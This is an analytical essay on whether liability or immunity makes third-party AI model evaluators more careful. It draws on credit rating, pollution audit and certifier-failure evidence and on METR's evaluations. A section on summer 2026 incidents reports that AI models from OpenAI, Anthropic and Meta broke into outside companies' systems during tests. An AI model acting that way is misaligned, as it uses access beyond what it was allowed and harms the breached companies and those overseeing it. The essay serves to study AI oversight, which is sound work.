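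Downgrades of simple companies were more informative after Dodd-Frank than before the crisis. Bond prices fell by an extra 0.71 to 1.11 percentage points in response, depending on how the researchers defined a simple company. They found no significant change for complex companies, such as banks or businesses operating in many places. Their explanation is that complex companies cost more to investigate, so the new penalties were not large enough to make the extra work worthwhile. If that is right, it is discouraging for AI evaluation, because a frontier model is much harder to examine than a typical company's finances.

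But liability may not have caused the improvement. Dodd-Frank also began to remove the rules that made high ratings valuable regardless of their accuracy. These rules remained more important for insurance companies and mutual funds, and the improvement came mainly from bonds that those investors held little of. The new liability covered all the bonds equally, so removing the rules probably caused some of the improvement.

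Francesca Toscano compared S&P, which borrowers pay, with Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that investors pay. Her summary in the Mike Ilitch School of Business' *Francesca Toscano's article accepted for publication in corporate finance journal* reports that S&P's ratings became lower than Egan-Jones's after the Act, but also more accurate. She judged accuracy partly by how rarely an agency made large changes to its ratings or reversed itself, and an agency could improve on that measure just by being reluctant to change its ratings.

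*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022) found that after the Dodd–Frank Act, agencies waited for more quarters of good financial results before raising a rating. Upgraded borrowers were also less likely than before to default or to have the upgrade reversed. The longer waits were concentrated in industries where lawsuits are common, which makes liability a more convincing explanation. The Act had little influence on downgrades. *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that agencies relied more on verifiable financial figures, and that this partly explained why ratings became better at predicting defaults.

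Verifiable figures are also easier to defend in court. Relying on them works well if they predict defaults, as they seem to. An AI evaluator worried about lawsuits might similarly prefer standard tests with clear scores, but these could miss an unfamiliar danger that an expert would have found by experimenting.

Duanmu and McBrayer (2024), in *Structural Drivers of Credit Rating Uncertainty*, found that credit rating agencies disagreed with one another more often after Dodd-Frank. This could mean that the agencies were making more mistakes or that they were thinking more independently.

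### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The most convincing evidence that incentives can make auditors honest comes from a trial that did not involve lawsuits. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, each highly polluting plant there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported the plant's emissions to the regulator.

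The auditors already faced a serious penalty. If an auditor filed a false report, the regulator could withdraw its certification and cancel its reports on other plants. But the regulator rarely had reliable evidence that a report was false. Plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing their measurements.

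The trial covered 473 plants in two regions over 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so it could not shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, compared with the roughly 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
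- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a plant was within the limit in 29% of their readings.

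The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through lower water pollution. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. It issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reason to believe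 those readings were genuine.

The trial introduced several changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result, because doing the work properly cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average payment rose by only 21,000. An auditor who kept inventing readings would have made more money than an honest one, unless someone caught them. Reported pollution jumped when the trial began paying auditors for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect. But the researchers did not randomize the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

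Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but stressed that the figures relied on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and they warned that auditors might eventually start colluding with the people who checked them. Still, the regulator began changing its rules in response to the results, according to 3ie, which helped fund the trial.

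### From frequent errors to rare catastrophes

The auditing studies suggest that auditors warn less when they are harder to sue, especially when a client's condition is open to interpretation. Most judgements about whether a frontier AI model is safe are also open to interpretation, so immunity could discourage warnings from AI evaluators too. There is less evidence that liability helps evaluators find more problems. The studies of corrected accounts and rating upgrades suggest that it can, but the false warnings found after Dodd-Frank show how it could instead make evaluators defensive.

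A financial auditor also has less to lose by giving a warning than an AI evaluator does. *There's no place like home* points out that a failing company is unlikely to pay substantial audit fees in future. But an AI evaluator may have to criticize a rich developer whose business it hopes to keep for decades. Liability that makes an auditor speak up might therefore not be enough to make an AI evaluator do so.

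Bankruptcies are also frequent and public. Shareholders know which firm audited the company and can sue while the evidence is fresh. In the effort model, by contrast, penalties did little to increase effort on dangers that seldom led to harm, so immunity for catastrophes alone may make evaluators less careful by a smaller amount than the auditing studies suggest. Immunity that also covered common failures would probably reduce their care more.

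Studying AI evaluators directly will not soon show whether liability makes them more careful. Dimitrov and colleagues could not measure missed defaults even with 26,625 announcements. At the FRONTIER Act's rate of about ten reviews a year, reaching that number would take more than 2,600 years.

None of the legal changes that researchers have studied went as far as section 5(q), either. Auditors remained liable for fraud after the 1995 Act and the changes in California and New Jersey, and investors could always sue a rating agency that knowingly issued a false rating. The effect of protecting evaluators who lie is therefore largely untested.

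The Gujarat trial offers a way to improve evaluators' work without waiting for a disaster or a lawsuit. Back-checks could reveal that an AI evaluator skipped a test or misreported its result. They would be much less reliable at revealing unforeseen dangers, because two teams testing an AI model could both fail to think of the same attack, whereas a second measurement of a chimney's emissions gives a fairly clear answer.

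## What happened to certifiers who passed dangerous products?

Catastrophes are too rare for the kind of statistics that researchers have on bankruptcies, but court files and official inquiries show what certifiers knew before some catastrophes and what they lost afterwards. The four cases below are a biased sample because they all ended badly. They can show how a certifier comes to approve something dangerous and what consequences it then faces, but not how many disasters the fear of a lawsuit has prevented.

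### The Brumadinho dam

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, stored waste from an iron ore mine near the town of Brumadinho behind a dam. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, an inspection company based in Munich, declared the dam stable. Vale had chosen the firm and was paying it. According to the *Q&A* by ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that supports the victims' complaint against TÜV SÜD, Brazilian mine owners are responsible for their dams' safety, and the authorities usually step in only when a certifier reports a problem. If TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, that would have alerted them.

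Some of TÜV SÜD's staff doubted that the dam was stable. In May 2018 one of them wrote in an email that "everything points that it won't pass", and in November, two months after the declaration, another email read "This dam has a liquefaction problem", according to Fox News (2019). Liquefaction happens when wet, apparently solid waste suddenly flows like a liquid. A dam's safety factor is roughly the strength of its material divided by the load on it, so a dam with a factor of 1 is about to fail. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a factor of 1.09, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. According to ECCHR's *Factsheet* (2026), criminal investigators concluded that the firm then lowered its standard so that the dam would pass.

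The engineers also knew they could lose the contract if they refused to certify the dam. Vale had already dismissed two firms that would not certify it. Prosecutors allege that Vale executives pressed Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, to sign "or risk losing the contract", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil prosecutor arrests employees of Vale, German auditing firm*. No criminal court has yet ruled on these allegations.

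The dam collapsed at 12:28 p.m. on January 25, 2019. The mine's canteen and offices stood directly below it. The mud killed 272 people, counting the unborn children of two pregnant women.

Nearly eight years later, the courts have not decided whether TÜV SÜD is to blame. Brazilian prosecutors charged 16 people, 11 from Vale and five from TÜV SÜD, mainly with homicide on the theory that they knowingly accepted the risk of killing someone. Hearings began in February 2026 and should run until May 2027. The Brazilian defendants have lost their engineering licences. In Munich, prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 but have not decided whether to charge him. According to ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, their time to do so will run out in January 2029.

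About 1,500 people are also suing the German parent company in Munich for €600 million. The trial resumed on December 2, 2026, after a six-month break. The next issue is whether the parent is responsible for what happened in Brazil, but the technical reports the court ordered had still not arrived the week before the trial resumed, according to KNA's *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter* (2026). The court is applying Brazilian law. The claimants argue that without the certificate there would have been evacuations, public warnings and limits on the mine's operation, according to their lawyers' article, Pogust Goodhead's *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026).

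TÜV SÜD's business has done well since the Brazilian dam collapse. The company stopped inspecting dams in 2019 and expected the disaster to cost it around €100 million, but its chief executive said that orders had not suffered, according to Insurance Journal's *German Firm Quits Safety Inspection Business Following Brazilian Dam Collapse* (2019). The group's revenue rose from €2.67 billion in 2021 to €3.64 billion in 2025, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. Customers did not abandon the company, though inflation and acquisitions probably account for part of the growth, and it might have grown faster without the disaster.

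Losing in Munich would cost the group much more. At the end of 2025 it had set aside €59.3 million for lawsuits and damages, mostly related to the dam. The claimants want ten times as much, about four years of profit at the 2025 level. According to the same report, the Brazilian subsidiary might not survive being held liable unless its owners gave it more money. Shavell's judgment-proof problem therefore applies to the subsidiary that signed the declaration, and the victims' compensation may depend on whether they can hold the parent company liable.

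TÜV SÜD had no immunity when its engineers certified Vale's dam. The engineers risked prison and their careers, and the company risked a huge lawsuit. But they would face those penalties only if the dam failed, whereas Vale could have replaced the firm immediately for refusing to certify it.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades. European law required a private certifier, called a notified body, to approve PIP's quality system. Manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a Cologne company that is separate from TÜV SÜD.

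TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not examine the company's business records or test the implants. PIP was filling most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, about 300,000 women had received PIP implants, many of which leaked or ruptured.

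PIP went bankrupt and could not pay damages, so the women turned to its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, the Associated Press reported. The certifier said its job was to inspect the manufacturing process and had never been to check the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

The European Court of Justice largely accepted this argument in *Schmitt* (2017). Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The court held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left the conditions for liability to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany four months later.

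Under this rule, a certifier must investigate once it sees a warning sign, but it has no general duty to check the records where one might appear. A certifier worried only about lawsuits therefore has an incentive not to check them, since knowing less could reduce its legal risk.

French courts took a stricter view, but only after more than ten years. In 2013, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate about 1,700 women. An appeals court cleared the company in 2015, which meant hundreds of women would have to repay the money. France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018 and ordered a retrial. TÜV Rheinland still maintained that PIP's fraud had been "undetectable", according to Medical Xpress (2018).

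In a separate case involving 20,000 women in 14 countries, another Toulon ruling had ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. In February 2021 an appeals court awarded that sum to more than 13,000 women. The judges found that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). If they were right, comparing PIP's purchase records with its production could have exposed a fraud that the certifier called undetectable.

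France's highest court ruled twice in 2024 that the certifier could be liable, because it should have made unannounced inspections or followed up on suspicious facts. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) summarize both rulings in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites them. Since 2021, European law has required certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit to each manufacturer every five years.

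The payments that the appeals court ordered in 2021 total about €39 million, or 1.3% of TÜV Rheinland's 2025 revenue. That revenue was €2.98 billion, up 9.7% from the year before, according to the company's *Unternehmensbilanz 2025* (2026). The final cost could be higher, since each €3,000 payment was only a first instalment. TÜV Rheinland is still a notified body for medical devices.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

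In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had delegated most of the detailed checking to Boeing employees who were authorized to act on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid these employees. A 2016 company survey, later obtained by congressional investigators, found that 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in the design, and the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. Boeing also assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would recognize a malfunction and respond within a few seconds.

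In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

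Boeing bore most of the consequences. The 737 MAX crashes cost it more than $20 billion, including a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department in 2021 over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Boeing agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in a further deal with prosecutors in 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. The only individual to stand trial was a former Boeing pilot, whom a jury acquitted in 2022.

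No court appears to have ordered the FAA to pay anything. Sovereign immunity would probably have protected it, since *Varig* also concerned the FAA's reliance on manufacturers' checks. A House committee condemned the agency's "grossly insufficient oversight" in a 2020 report. Foreign regulators also stopped deferring to the FAA. China and Europe grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and Europe's regulator insisted on doing its own review of the redesigned plane.

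But the FAA also came out of the disaster with more power. A December 2020 law required it to approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and directed manufacturers to tell the agency more about critical systems. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. It began returning part of that job to Boeing in September 2025, after renewing the company's authority to act on its behalf for three more years.

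### The Ali Enterprises factory

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, mainly for the German discount retailer KiK. The factory was certified under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. Factories hire their own certifiers under this standard, and Ali Enterprises had hired RINA, an Italian company, which relied on a local subcontractor for the inspection.

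*Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012) reported that RINA issued the certificate three weeks before a fire on September 11, 2012. More than 250 workers died, many because locked exits and barred windows trapped them. RINA responded that its audit was about two months before the fire, and that photographs appeared to show substantially different conditions from those its auditors had seen. This is possible, since an owner can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again the next day. It seems less likely that the owner added all the window bars in those two months.

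A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. It sentenced two men to death and four gatekeepers to life in prison, but the factory's owners walked free, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. In 2023 a higher court upheld the death sentences and acquitted the gatekeepers. Auditors check exits so that people can escape a fire whatever its cause, so the arson does not excuse a poor audit. Similarly, an evaluator that overlooks weak safeguards in an AI model could not excuse itself by pointing out that a criminal exploited them.

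RINA seems to have paid the victims' families nothing, while KiK, which was not a certifier, agreed to pay the victims more than $5 million. By 2020, legal attempts to hold RINA accountable in Italy and KiK accountable in Germany had both failed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan*. The families and their supporters had also complained to an Italian government office that mediates disputes about companies' conduct abroad. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, RINA refused to sign the resulting agreement, which would have required it to pay the families and improve its audits. The office could only recommend that RINA make a "humanitarian gesture". In 2021 the campaigners complained that they could not get a useful response from RINA, and there is no sign of a later judgment against it.

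In another disaster, a ferry that RINA had certified on behalf of Panama sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Relatives sued RINA in Genoa, and the company tried to claim state immunity. The European Court of Justice held in 2020 that this kind of technical certification does not normally entitle a private company to that immunity.

### Why the certifiers failed

The table compares the four cases. For the 737 MAX, the certifier is the FAA, although Boeing's own employees did most of the checking.

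| Case | Who chose and paid for the checks | How the certifier failed | Harm | What the certifier had suffered by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brumadinho dam | Vale, the owner | Signed despite its own engineers' doubts | 272 deaths | Criminal trial of five staff; lost engineering licences; €600 million claim pending |
| PIP implants | PIP, the manufacturer | Never compared gel purchases with production | Faulty implants in many of about 300,000 women | Payments of €3,000 each to thousands of women |
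| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, for the employees who acted for the FAA | Did not examine the final software closely | 346 deaths | Harsh criticism and less trust abroad, but more power at home |
| Ali Enterprises | The factory | Certified a building that workers could not escape from | More than 250 deaths | A recommendation to make a "humanitarian gesture" |

No certifier in the table went out of business or lost its authority to certify. Individual engineers in Brazil suffered the harshest professional penalty. These outcomes are some evidence against relying on reputation to keep evaluators careful, at least when they are large firms with thousands of other clients. A small AI evaluator that tests only frontier models could be more vulnerable to reputational damage.

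The certifiers failed for different reasons, and immunity would affect some of these more than others. TÜV Rheinland had little reason to inspect PIP closely. PIP, its client, was satisfied with announced visits, the rules did not clearly require more, and no court had yet made a notified body pay patients in a similar case. The French rulings have since given certifiers a financial reason to read purchase records, and immunity would remove it.

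At Brumadinho, the certifier's engineers did find the danger in Vale's dam, but Vale's power to replace them seems to have mattered more than their findings. Immunity from lawsuits has less effect on this kind of failure, which Congress could better prevent by not letting clients choose their own certifiers. Immunity would still have some effect. Two other firms refused to certify the dam and lost Vale's business. Nobody knows how much they feared being sued, but with immunity they would have had less to lose by certifying it.

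A certifier can also follow its standard and still miss a danger that the standard does not cover. According to RINA, the body that accredits SA8000 certifiers significantly revised the standard after the Karachi fire, particularly on fire safety, which suggests that the old version was too weak. The assumption about pilots' reactions on the 737 MAX was a similar problem, because even a careful and honest engineer could have accepted it. The threat of a lawsuit does little to improve a standard if certifiers have a good defence in court when they follow it.

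These explanations overlap. The FAA accepted a bad assumption and failed to look closely at a system that had changed, and some of the people checking on its behalf felt pressure from their employer. In Karachi, an inspector should have noticed the bars on the windows even under a weak standard.

If an immunity clause like section 5(q) of the FRONTIER Act had covered dams, factories and medical devices, it would have blocked ordinary negligence claims over Brumadinho and Karachi, because each disaster killed more than 50 people in a single incident. The Brumadinho families could have used the engineers' emails to argue willful misconduct, but they would have had to show that the engineers disregarded a highly probable danger. The PIP victims could still have sued as they did, because their injuries happened one at a time.

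### The AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. One of the models was already public and another was still in testing. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered three outside companies' systems months earlier, after a contractor set up a test incorrectly. Meta disclosed its own incident soon afterwards.

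Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. Both support the FRONTIER Act, and Freedman runs Fathom, the non-profit that promotes independent verification. Their claim is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public itself. Outside testers have also found at least one problem since then. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four break-ins but not a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

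It is harder to establish whether outside evaluators had reviewed the models before the incidents. Freedman and Hadfield mention METR and Apollo Research as having relevant expertise, but do not say whether either had tested these models, what any earlier review had found, or whether any evaluator faced consequences for missing something. These omissions do not establish either that no outsider reviewed the models or that one did and missed the danger.

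Judging an evaluator fairly requires knowing which version of the model it received and when, what the developer asked it to test, and what it reported. The dates are especially important for the OpenAI incident because an evaluator hired to review a model before release may not yet have received one that is still in testing, in which case it cannot have missed anything. A rule that requires a review only before public release would not prevent accidents during earlier tests.

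The scope of a review matters just as much. An evaluator hired to measure a model's abilities might correctly report that it is very good at breaking into computer systems, but never examine whether the developer's own tests could reach real systems. The review would have covered the wrong question, as seems to have happened in part in Karachi. The threat of a lawsuit would have helped only if it led the evaluator to insist on a broader review.

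But the Anthropic incidents also suggest that nobody had enough reason to look. The evidence was in Anthropic's records for months, and the company found it only after OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. An outside evaluator with access to those records and a reason to read them might have found it earlier, just as someone comparing PIP's gel purchases with its production could have discovered the fraud.

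Freedman and Hadfield point out that if Boeing found a structural problem while testing a plane, it would not decide alone whether the plane could fly. For the 737 MAX, this protection was weaker than it sounds, because Boeing employees did most of the checking for the government. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be an improvement because they would be separate companies with no financial ties to the industry beyond their fees. But each developer would still hire its own verifier, as Vale hired TÜV SÜD.

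## Who puts pressure on evaluators to pass a model?

Vale dismissed two firms that would not certify its dam before it found one that would. A law protecting inspectors from lawsuits would not have protected them from dismissal. Immunity reduces the consequences an evaluator faces for missing a danger but not for reporting one, so its effect depends partly on how developers treat evaluators that report dangers.

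### When immunity changes what an evaluator reports

In the effort model, immunity mainly stopped the evaluator from looking for dangers. Immunity can also affect whether an evaluator reports a danger it has already found, perhaps by accident. Staying silent costs a fully liable evaluator $25 million on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000 million), compared with $2.5 million for an immune evaluator with a $100 million licence.

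| Business lost by reporting | Fully liable evaluator | Immune evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | Reports | Reports |
| $5 million | Reports | Stays silent |
| $30 million | Stays silent | Stays silent |

Immunity from consequences for missed risks changes whether an evaluator reports a risk only when reporting it would cost the evaluator between $2.5 million and $25 million. If developers rarely punished evaluators for bad news, even an immune evaluator would report the risks it happened to find.

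These figures may make the immune evaluator look worse than it is, because hiding a known danger is riskier than overlooking one, since a colleague might leak the finding. An evaluator would also report a known danger if it minded public harm just over 5% as much as its own losses, whereas it had to mind public harm 25% as much before it would pay to look for a danger. A developer may therefore gain more by influencing what evaluators examine than by asking them to hide what they have found.

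### What counts as capture

In his classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. A rule that is worth $100 million to five companies gives each of them reason to lobby, but if it costs 100 million households a dollar each, hardly any household will object. In one test, Stigler used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

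Stigler was explaining why governments adopt the rules they do. Critics have since applied the word "capture" to almost any decision that pleases an industry, including some that were simply correct. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter test. Someone alleging capture should:

1. Say what the public interest required.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
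3. Show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to bring it about.

They also distinguished strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm. An AI evaluator that softens a few findings but catches most dangers would be weakly captured, and abolishing it would be a mistake.

In the same book, the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, in which officials come to share the industry's outlook without anyone offering them anything. He was writing about how finance was regulated before the 2008 crisis, and thought this happened when regulators saw the people they regulated as part of their own group, admired them or knew them socially. Cultural capture is hard to prove, since an official who agrees with the industry may just have heard a good argument. It also fits the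 third part of Carpenter and Moss's test badly, because officials can become friends with people in the industry without being lobbied.

### Does the revolving door make officials lenient?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates. An official who wants a job at a company might go easy on it, but might also be strict to show skills worth hiring.

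Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas in 2015, using the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 of the SEC's civil cases over misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more aggressive, for example in how much money they recovered, though those based in Washington showed some sign of leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found in 2014 that more American bank regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy. This suggests banks were hiring people who understood the rules, more than rewarding people who had ignored them.

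Other researchers have found evaluators favouring their future employers. In 2018 Tabakovic and Wollmann reported that American patent examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to firms that later hired them. Elisabeth Kempf's 2020 study of Moody's analysts found that those who went on to work for investment banks had been more accurate than their colleagues, except when they rated products that their future employer had underwritten.

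The hope of an industry job thus seems to make officials better at their work in general but more lenient toward the company they end up joining. This is less reassuring for AI than for finance, because an SEC lawyer can choose among many law firms, while a tester who hopes to work on frontier models has only a few possible employers and is probably already testing one of them.

### The offshore drilling regulator

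The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and regulated their safety. On April 20, 2010, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

There was already plenty of evidence that the agency was too close to the industry. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that about a third of the staff of a Denver office that sold the government's share of oil and gas had accepted gifts from companies. A second investigation, published a month after the blowout, found that some inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with that company,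 and found no violations.

The Lake Charles office also looks like a case of cultural capture. Its manager told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry," and said most of the inspectors had worked on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected.

The industry also influenced the rules. In 1991 the MMS considered requiring companies to adopt formal safety management systems. The oil industry's trade association offered to write a voluntary standard instead, and the MMS accepted. The agency made such systems compulsory only in October 2010, after the disaster.

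But these facts don't show that capture caused the blowout. The gifts in Denver had nothing to do with drilling safety, and nobody has shown that a favour led the agency to approve BP's well. Federal rules required BP to show that its blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a runaway well, could cut through the drill pipe. The engineer who approved the permit testified that he had not checked for this proof and that nobody had told him to. The agency was also badly short of staff, with 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf.

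In another chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan argues that the MMS was largely doing what elected politicians wanted, which was to produce more oil and revenue. If so, a stricter ban on gifts would have achieved little. The Obama administration's main remedy was to split the agency, separating safety from leasing and revenue collection.

AI evaluation could face a similar conflict. The Commerce Department houses CAISSI and would license verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, but its traditional job is to promote American business. An official who withdrew a verifier's licence could delay products that the rest of the department was trying to help American companies sell.

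### Choosing and paying the verifier

Under most current proposals, developers would choose and pay their verifiers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) compares this with how borrowers shopped for generous credit ratings before 2008. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a law that lets a state agency approve up to five independent verification organizations for a multiyear pilot.

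Supporters of this approach often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products even though manufacturers pay for the testing. Weil makes a good case that UL faces different pressures from AI evaluators. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, and it earned its reputation while it answered to them. Manufacturers pay today, but their customers still want honest tests because a faulty kettle usually hurts the person who bought it. An AI cyberattack, by contrast, may hurt people who were never the developer's customers.

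The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that passed every model, as the FRONTIER Act provides. Weil objects that this would require officials who can second-guess technical judgements and resist powerful companies. If the government had enough of those officials, it would have less need of private verifiers. He may be overstating the difficulty, since repeating a sample of tests takes fewer experts than running them all. But the officials would still have to withstand pressure from AI companies, which are much richer relative to the people checking them than Louisiana's oil companies were.

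In a market with about five clients, a verifier that worked for two of them would know that losing one could cost it half its revenue, so a developer would not need to make threats to put pressure on it.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations. It accepts access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Of the 15 evaluation reports listed there, METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. METR can also test other companies' models after release, but it needs a company's consent to examine a model before release or to learn how the company uses it internally.

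METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about the effects of evaluators' dependence on AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. Each company could leave any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another company joined and dropped out.

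METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies shaped the project. It designed the silent exit partly for that reason, set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Any careful evaluator should drop claims it can't defend, but METR might have kept a flattering claim on equally weak evidence, and outsiders can't check whether it did.

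Unlike with some of METR's earlier work, the companies did not have the right to approve the final report, which made it more independent. Elsewhere, developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what becomes public, usually under contracts that outsiders never see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) showed how much an evaluator with deep access may have to leave out. METR was trying to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times. It concluded that Anthropic was probably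 improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also secured the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

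Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If its research has become twice as fast, the details of how would be valuable to competitors, and publishing them could speed up a technology that Anthropic considers dangerous. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could make the same redactions, and readers can't tell the difference. The public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate based on benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed them. To believe the figure of two, readers have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see.

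The redactions from METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 were much lighter. Replying to a question about that report on the forum LessWrong, Sato listed the redacted material as details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. None of these affected the conclusions. The change probably reflects better access more than a loss of independence, since an evaluator that sees more secrets has more to leave out. But redaction weakens the penalty for missing a risk, because outsiders would struggle to notice if METR misread the hidden evidence. Its reputation would therefore be safer than that of a researcher who publishes all their data.

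Secrecy also limits what colleagues can check. Under METR's six-level confidentiality policy, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename (METR, 2026). The policy also covers METR's relationships with AI companies and some of its funding. These precautions help METR get companies to share their secrets, but they also mean that few people inside METR could notice a colleague going easy on a developer.

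### Friends and former colleagues

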